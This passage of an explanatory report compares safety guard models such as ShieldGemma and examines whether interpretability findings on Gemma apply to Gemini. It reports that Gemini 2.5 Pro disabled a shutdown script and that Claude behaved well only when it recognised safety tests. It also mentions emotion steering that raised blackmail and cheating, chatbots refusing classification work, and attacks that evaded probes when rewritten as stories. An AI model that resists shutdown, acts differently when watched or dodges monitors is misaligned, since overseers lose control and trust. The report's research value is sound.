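When Liu, Gao and colleagues tested ShieldGemma 9B using this formula, it caught 85 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests but only 123 of the 239 in HarmBench (51%). Llama Guard 3 caught 234 of the HarmBench prompts.

The difference in topics probably explains much of this gap. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists the topics in each dataset. SimpleSafetyTests is mostly about suicide, physical harm, illegal items and child abuse, but it also includes scams. HarmBench also covers copyright violations, disinformation and cybercrime, which ShieldGemma's four policies don't mention.

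To see the effect on recall, take an invented dataset of 100 prompts labelled "unsafe":

| Harm | Prompts | Caught by the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, self-harm, hate speech and harassment | 50 | 45 |
| Copyright violations | 20 | 0 |
| Disinformation | 15 | 2 |
| Hacking and fraud | 15 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 51 |

The guard catches 90% of the harms that its policies cover, but only 51% of those in the whole dataset. ShieldGemma's actual recall on HarmBench is also 51%, so a guard that applies its own policies well could get such a score. We would need HarmBench results by topic to know whether this explains ShieldGemma's score. For a developer who has to block requests for help with hacking, the lower figure is the relevant one, whatever the reason for it.

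Other guard models have the same problem when a test includes risks outside their categories. Kang and colleagues tested several on 27 kinds of risk from the EU AI Act. The first Llama Guard averaged an F1 of 0.13, with scores for individual risks ranging from 0 to 0.69.

Thresholds also affect the comparison. Outside testers often have to fix one in advance, typically 0.5, but Google didn't. For example, if a guard scores three harmful texts at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and every harmless text below 0.30, its AU-PRC is a perfect 1, and so is its F1 at a threshold of 0.32. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1 is zero because it flags nothing.

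For ShieldGemma 9B, the actual effect of the threshold seems much smaller. Google reported F1 scores of 69.4 on ToxicChat and 82.1 on OpenAI Moderation at the best threshold, while Liu, Gao and colleagues measured 67.9 and 78.6. These gaps of 1.5 and 3.5 points also include the effect of any other differences between the evaluations. The threshold is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for much lower scores elsewhere, such as the model's 57.7 on WildGuardTest prompts.

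ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time, so testers also have to decide how to apply it to several. They can run it once per policy and keep the highest probability, as Google did, or put several policies into one prompt, which Google didn't train it for. They may also change the recommended wording, and ShieldGemma is sensitive to such changes.

The Qwen Team's figures imply that ShieldGemma 9B caught 72 prompts instead of 85 on SimpleSafetyTests, and 104 instead of 123 on HarmBench. The model and the prompts were the same, so the difference must come from how the two teams ran the test.

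The *GuardReasoner* paper reports terrible results for ShieldGemma 2B, which caught only 3 of the 100 obviously harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. Liu, Gao and colleagues say they ran each rival with its original code, but they don't explain the low score. The cause was probably a faulty prompt or an unsuitable threshold, since the 2B model performs about as well as the 9B model on GuardBench and in Google's own tests.

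### False alarms on harmless text

The outside tests suggest that ShieldGemma's bigger problem is missing harmful content, although Google warns that it may be too strict. ToxicChat provides the best evidence on false alarms because it contains real prompts from users of an online chatbot. Its test set has 362 toxic prompts and 2,491 harmless ones.

ShieldGemma 9B's F1 of 67.9 means it wrongly flagged at most 14% of the harmless prompts. That maximum, 342 false alarms, assumes it caught all 362 toxic prompts. If it caught fewer, it must also have raised fewer false alarms to get the same F1. At a recall of 70%, for example, it would have wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless prompts.

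Researchers disagree about how much false alarms should count. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 guards, treats recall as the critical measure because missing harmful content is riskier than raising a false alarm. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company that worked with Nvidia on its guard test, argues for measuring missed harm, false alarms, speed and cost together, since the importance of each depends on the product.

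The second approach is better for most services, because harmless messages usually far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service handles 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful:

| Guard | Recall | False alarm rate | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 900 | 9,900 |
| B | 75% | 2% | 750 | 1,980 |

Guard A catches 150 more harmful messages but blocks 7,920 more harmless ones. That might be acceptable for a children's helpline, but in a general chatbot it would annoy thousands of people every day.

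A guard model can raise a false alarm by classifying a response based on the user's question instead of the response itself. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on blank responses, which can't be harmful. The average probability it assigned to a blank response being safe was 63% after a harmless question and 16% after a harmful one. A guard with this fault may flag a polite refusal. ShieldGemma also takes the user's question as input when classifying a response, so developers should test it for the same fault.

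Some apparent false alarms come from labelling mistakes in the dataset. Liu, Gao and colleagues asked three people to relabel examples that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong. With the corrected labels, the F1 of GuardReasoner 8B on ToxicChat rose from 78.8 to 90.0, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 53.1 to 54.7. But the annotators reviewed only GuardReasoner's errors and could see its explanations. This favours GuardReasoner, so the size of its gain isn't good evidence of how many labels were wrong.

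### Calibration

Liu, Huang and colleagues measured how well nine guards' confidence matches their accuracy, using the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted verdicts into groups by confidence, then compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of texts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a guard model classifies 60 texts with an average confidence of 95% and gets 80% of them right. It classifies another 40 texts with an average confidence of 65% and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%. The researchers say an ECE above 10% is typically considered poor.

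All nine guards had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10%. WildGuard's ECE was 14.4% on prompts and 18.8% on responses, and Llama Guard 3's was 16.1% and 24.0%. Both gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. A guard can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 out of 100 but an ECE of 34.9%.

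Liu, Huang and colleagues left ShieldGemma out of their calibration study because it checks one policy per run and its policies don't match those of the public datasets. These differences make testing harder, but researchers could still measure calibration separately for each policy on suitably labelled data. Without such a test, developers should use ShieldGemma's scores to rank texts, not as literal probabilities.

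Another problem is that the highest score across policies isn't a calibrated overall verdict, even when each policy's score is perfectly calibrated. If a text has a 0.3 probability of violating each of the four policies, and the violations are independent, the chance that it violates at least one is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, but the highest score is still 0.3. Real violations overlap, so the true figure will often be lower than 0.76.

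The usual remedy for poor calibration is to adjust the temperature, called T in ShieldGemma's formula. This helped the other guards only a little. For example, it lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE on responses from 24.0% to 22.0% and left its ECE on prompts unchanged. The researchers had fitted the temperature on a different dataset. Fitting it on 100 examples similar to the test data worked better. A developer can fit T for each ShieldGemma policy using labelled messages from their own service.

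### Languages other than English

Google generated ShieldGemma's synthetic training data in English, so we might expect it to do badly in other languages. GuardBench has over 30,000 prompts each in German, French, Italian and Spanish, and ShieldGemma's scores fall only moderately:

| Model | F1 in English | Average F1 in the other four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 90.1 | 85.5 |
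| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.5 | 77.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 77.4 | 71.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.2 | 71.3 |
| MD-Judge 7B | 86.1 | 68.5 |

ShieldGemma loses about six points, compared with almost 18 for MD-Judge, another guard from 2024. IBM Research also trained Granite Guardian only on English and attributes its good results to the multilingual language model it is built on. The same explanation could apply to ShieldGemma, which is built on Gemma 2.

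These are four widely used European languages, so the result is weak evidence about performance in Thai or Swahili. Qwen3Guard is a more natural candidate for a service with users in many countries because it supports 119 languages and dialects. Its developers translated training data into 15 additional languages, and only about 22% of the training set is in English. Coverage may still be weaker in the other languages, since the listed translations include far fewer than 119.

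### Cost per call

Most other guard models check a message against all their categories in one run, while ShieldGemma takes four. Some, including WildGuard, can also judge a prompt and its response together.

Suppose a message has 300 tokens and each policy adds 150 tokens of instructions. Four runs, one per policy, process 1,800 tokens. A rival model that covers all its categories in one 500-token instruction processes 800. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters, so four runs of ShieldGemma 2B would take about a quarter less computation than one run of an 8B rival, while four runs of the 9B model would take about two and a half times as much.

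Developers can reduce this computation because the policy comes after the user's message in the prompt. Software that caches the shared start of the prompts can process the message once and then add each policy, which cuts the total from 1,800 tokens to about 900. This works less well for checking chatbot responses in the format from Google's paper, where the policy comes before the response, so the model has to process the response again for every policy.

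To measure the extra cost of written explanations, Liu, Gao and colleagues compared their 8B model with a version of the same size that doesn't reason:

| 8B model | Tokens written per query | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 17 | 13.9 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 260 | 35.8 ms |

A model of this size can't write a single 260-token answer in 36 milliseconds, so the times must be averages over many queries processed at once. A single verdict would take much longer. ShieldGemma avoids this delay because it doesn't have to write an explanation.

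### ShieldGemma among the guards of 2026

*TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, compares the features of open guards. These are some of its entries:

| Guard | Year | Training examples | Explains its verdict | Accepts custom categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B and 9B | 2024 | 10,500 | No | No |
| WildGuard 7B | 2024 | 86,759 | No | No |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 2025 | Not given | No | No |
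| NemotronGuard 8B (Nvidia) | 2025 | 514,617 | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 2025 | Not given | Yes | Yes |
| Octopus 14B | 2026 | 200,000 | Yes | No |

The "No" for ShieldGemma's custom categories is debatable, since developers can put any policy into its prompt. But it has performed poorly with unfamiliar policies, so it is safer to assume that its categories are fixed. For a rule such as a bank's ban on investment tips, gpt-oss-safeguard is a better starting point because OpenAI built it to read the developer's own policy and reason about it, but it is larger and has to write out its reasoning. *Granite Guardian* (2024) also supports custom risks and can check whether an answer is supported by the documents a chatbot retrieved.

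Newer guards aren't always more accurate. In the Qwen Team's tests, Llama Guard 4 scored 3.5 points lower than Llama Guard 3 on prompts. Qwen3Guard's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged about 85, compared with 70 for ShieldGemma 27B, even with "controversial" counted the same way in every test. Qwen3Guard's own developers ran these tests, which include harms outside ShieldGemma's policies, so the results overstate the difference for a service that needs only Google's four categories. Even so, it's hard to justify running the 27B model without first testing a much smaller model. Qwen3Guard also has a version that checks each token as the chatbot writes, so an application can stop a harmful answer partway through.

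ShieldGemma's probability scores are less distinctive than they were at its release. Liu, Huang and colleagues calculated similar probabilities for nine other guards from the scores of their label words. ShieldGemma still offers a separate score for each of its four policies. For example, a forum whose members enjoy heated arguments could block hate speech at a score of 0.5 but harassment only at 0.8. The 2B model is a reasonable choice for such a forum if its concerns match the policies, particularly for screening posts similar to the web text in the OpenAI Moderation dataset.

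Like other dedicated guards, ShieldGemma also avoids the refusals that can occur when general chatbots are used as moderators. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused 37% of their requests to classify text and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 46%, apparently because the text could be harmful. An application that reads only ShieldGemma's "Yes" and "No" scores always gets a result. However, people can evade any guard model, so developers also need safeguards that don't depend on its output.

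## Whether findings on Gemma hold for Gemini

Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope 2 tools on ten models, all versions of Gemma 3, so anything outsiders learn about Gemini from the tools has to be inferred from Gemma. A January 2026 news report, InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior*, opens by describing Gemma Scope 2 as a set of tools for interpreting Gemini 3. If that were true, outsiders could now inspect Google's main product. The report correctly names Gemma 3 further down.

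### What could carry over

Earlier we saw that Gemma 2 has latents that track whether the model recognises a name, and that these affect whether it answers. If someone says that this result holds for Gemini, they could mean any of the following:

| What carries over | In this example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The method | SAEs would find useful latents in Gemini too | The same method tested on both models |
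| The kind of mechanism | Gemini also tracks whether it recognises a name, and this affects its answers | Causal experiments inside both models |
| The particular latent or circuit | The direction found in Gemma has a counterpart in Gemini with the same effects | A translation between the two models' activations, then a causal test |

The method could work on Gemini even if the findings on Gemma don't hold there. For example, an SAE trained on Gemini might show that Gemini handles unfamiliar names completely differently from Gemma.

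Showing that a particular latent carries over takes the most work, because its direction is a list of numbers (4,608 of them in Gemma 2 27B) that has no meaning in another model. A researcher first has to learn a linear map between the models from concepts whose directions are known in both. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0) in a small model and (0, 2, 0) in a large one, while "cat" is (0, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The map then turns (1, 1), the small model's direction for "pet", into (1, 2, 1). If the large model's direction for "pet" is close to that, the researcher can steer the large model with it and check whether the effect is the same as in the small one. Only Google can do this with Gemini, and it doesn't appear to have published such a test.

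### Reasons to expect some transfer

Gemma shares research and technology with Gemini, and models trained in similar ways on similar data tend to learn similar things. For instance, latents for recognised names turned up in both Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Size alone doesn't stop SAEs from working either. In 2024, Anthropic trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4, both leading commercial models at the time. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats this as a basic test that SAEs passed, since nothing broke at that scale. But the team says it learned little from such early work about whether SAEs can make any activation interpretable, which was the question that led it to study them.

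### A finding on Claude repeated on Gemma

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions as directions, arranged much as people arrange them when rating emotion words. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on the 27B base model of Gemma 2:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions.
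2. Gemma processed the stories, and Hollowell averaged its residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards.
3. Subtracting the average over all emotions from the average for one emotion gave that emotion's direction. Hollowell then removed the parts that also vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.
4. Hollowell found the two axes along which the 171 directions differ most and compared them with human ratings of 45 emotions.

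The ratings cover valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how energetic it is).

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B base |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the first axis | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Its correlation with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Variance along the second axis | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Its correlation with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Despite the close match, Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as replicated, because it appeared only in later layers and with the full set of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43.

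If two companies' models agree this well, Gemma and Gemini plausibly do too. However, the agreement may have little to do with how the models compute. Directions built from Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors used before any layer runs, already correlated with valence at 0.48. Much of the shared structure may come from how people use emotion words in English, which any language model would learn. Both studies also used stories written by Claude, which could have contributed to the agreement.

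The safety-relevant finding in the Claude study was that steering with some emotion directions caused Claude to be more likely to blackmail or to cheat on tasks. Hollowell didn't test this on Gemma, so the replication is evidence that the two models represent emotions similarly, but not that those representations affect their behavior in the same way.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) also found a valence axis in two smaller models, with correlations of up to 0.83 in Gemma 4 E4B and 0.76 in Apertus 8B, an open model. But the representations changed abruptly partway through the layers only in Apertus, which suggests that models can form a similar arrangement of emotions in different ways.

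### The same measurement on three sizes of Gemma

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) tested the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B. To see whether particular directions carry over between models, Hollowell fitted a linear map for each pair of models on four fifths of the emotions and used it to predict the directions of the rest. In all 15 pairs, the predicted direction for the median held-out emotion was closer to that emotion's actual direction than to those of the other 170 emotions.

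This is the best evidence here that a direction found in a small model can have an identifiable counterpart in a larger one. But maps between the models' token embeddings did even better, placing every held-out emotion correctly. The result could therefore mostly reflect the models' shared vocabulary, and it may not extend to latents for concepts like deception.

The 27B models also differed from the smaller ones in a way that the smaller models' results did not predict. Hollowell looked for the earliest layer at which an emotion's direction promotes the emotion's own word, meaning that the word ranks among the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens. For the typical emotion, this was the first layer in the 2B and 9B models but layer 23, halfway through, in the 27B models. Size may not be the cause, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the 27B model from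 scratch. The same uncertainty would affect any comparison with Gemini, which differs from Gemma in both size and training.

### A behaviour that Gemma and Gemini share

The closest match between Gemma and Gemini is an unusual tendency to express frustration. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. In the longest conversations, which had eight turns, over 70% of those with Gemma 3 27B were rated 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

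Gemini 2.5 Flash also apologised at length for its "astounding inability" to solve a puzzle, but its text didn't become incoherent, as Gemma's sometimes did. The problem may have persisted in later versions, since Google DeepMind reports finding "My trust in reality is fading" in Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts.

Soligo and colleagues traced the behaviour in Gemma to chat training. They had base and chat models continue the same partly written answers. When the opening was neutral, 6% of continuations from Gemma's chat model were highly frustrated, compared with 2% from its base model. The chat versions of Qwen and OLMo, another open model, produced none. Further training Gemma's chat model on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers cut its share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%.

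Gemini's chat training may have the same flaw as Gemma's, which would explain why the behaviour appears in both of Google's model families and in none of the others. But Soligo and colleagues could test Gemini only through its responses. Without its base model or activations, they couldn't check whether the cause was the same or whether the same fix would work.

### Behaviour that small models don't have

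Google DeepMind says that covering models with up to 27 billion parameters is essential for studying behaviour that appears only at scale. It gives the example of C2S Scale, a model of that size that helped find a possible new pathway for cancer therapy. Google acknowledges in the announcement that it didn't train Gemma Scope 2 on this model, so the example only illustrates what the tools might one day explain.

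The argument is also a reason to doubt that findings on Gemma hold for Gemini. If some behaviour appears at 27B but not at 4B, other behaviour may appear only in models much larger than 27B, and an SAE trained on Gemma 3 can't have a latent for something that Gemma 3 doesn't do.

Gemini also differs in architecture from the models Gemma Scope covers. Gemini 2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP units, while Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use all of theirs. Transcoders designed for Gemma's MLP sublayers would therefore need changes to describe Gemini's.

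Long reasoning and tool use are also hard to study with attribution graphs, because each graph explains the choice of one token. Suppose a Gemini agent writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, runs several programs and then deletes the wrong file. A graph for the token that names the file might show only that the model copied the name from its earlier reasoning. To find the mistake, a researcher would have to know which earlier tokens to examine. Some of those tokens would also depend on random sampling or on what the programs returned.

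### Activation probes on Gemini

Google has tested one interpretability method directly on Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because Gemini computes its activations anyway, running a probe takes far less compute than having a second language model read every prompt.

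Long prompts caused the difficulty. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then hid harmful requests among code repositories in prompts of up to about a million tokens. An ordinary linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. If the probe flags any average above 0, it will flag a harmful request of 20 tokens that score 4 each, because the average is 4. If the same request appears with 980 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each, the average is (80 − 980) ÷ 1,000 = −0.9, so the probe does not flag it.

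The researchers instead chose a design that calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, that average is still 4, however much code surrounds the request. The drawback is that a longer prompt has more windows, and any one could cause a false alarm.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
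|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

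An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Training it on long prompts fixed it but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe did nearly as well without training on long prompts. The overall error also includes other tests, and it counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of their probe outperformed every Gemini model used as a classifier, but in their table Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower error, 2.04% compared with 2.50% for the probe. Their case for probes doesn't depend on this claim, because combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. The probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error bars are wide, though.

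All of the classifiers are fairly easy to fool. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

Google has since added probes against cyber misuse to the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings "informed" this work, so the deployed probes may differ from those in the table.

The researchers also tried their designs on the 9B base model of Gemma 2, using 12 of the classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of SAEs and probes. The plain attention probe was among the best designs, with a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression. Probing therefore works on both models, but a developer who picked a design from the Gemma results could easily have chosen the attention probe, which missed 88% of the long attacks on Gemini.

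The main cause was probably the test data, since the Gemma tasks used the same kind of text for training and testing. Gemma 2 can't process prompts anywhere near a million tokens long, so no test on it could have revealed the problem.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks specific safety problems and tries the simplest methods first. One reason is that most existing techniques work poorly with large models, complex environments, agents and long reasoning, all of which are more relevant to Gemini than to Gemma 2.

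For example, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems in a computer terminal. The model did this after it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Methods that use activations took substantial resources to apply to such a large model, so the team began by reading Gemini's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The team didn't need an SAE or a smaller model as a stand-in for Gemini.

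The team that built Gemma Scope mainly expects methods to carry over from research on small models. It thinks that most findings on models far from future systems aren't directly useful, except to show which methods work. For example, it considers the study of known and unknown names more important as evidence that SAEs can reveal something unexpected than as a finding about hallucination.

Simple steering methods usually beat SAEs in tests on Gemma, and a similar pattern seems to hold on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude had shown no misaligned behaviour in its safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. No method Anthropic tried, including SAEs, suppressed this recognition better than a steering direction made from a single pair of prompts. When Anthropic subtracted this direction, Claude misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

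A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagrees with the team's new priorities, arguing that planning for practical results within ten years steers researchers away from fundamental discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how people would use theirs. Gemma is a sensible place to start looking for general principles of how language models work because anyone can repeat the experiments. But a principle found there would still have to be tested on larger models before anyone relied on it for Gemini.

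### Why ShieldGemma doesn't reveal Gemini's filters

ShieldGemma doesn't have this transfer problem, because it can classify text from any model, including Gemini. Google released it for other developers and, by default, used Gemini to write the prompts in ShieldGemma's synthetic training data. Neither fact shows which filters Google runs on its own products, including Gemini, or that ShieldGemma is a copy of them.

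The probes that Google has described use Gemini's activations to detect cyberattacks, while ShieldGemma classifies text and has no policy on hacking. A request for code to break into a server might therefore pass ShieldGemma and still trigger a probe. The probes are also not evidence of how Google screens Gemini for harassment or hate speech.

Comparing ShieldGemma's responses with Gemini's wouldn't settle whether findings on one hold for the other. If Gemini declines a request, the cause could be its own safety training, a probe or a separate text classifier, and the user usually can't tell which. If the two systems agreed on 950 of 1,000 prompts, that might only mean that most of the prompts were obviously harmful or harmless.

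Even if Google used ShieldGemma on Gemini, it could have changed the policies or the threshold. Getting a jailbreak past the public version of ShieldGemma is therefore not evidence that it would get past Gemini's filters, and we can't use ShieldGemma's false alarms to estimate how often Gemini blocks harmless requests.
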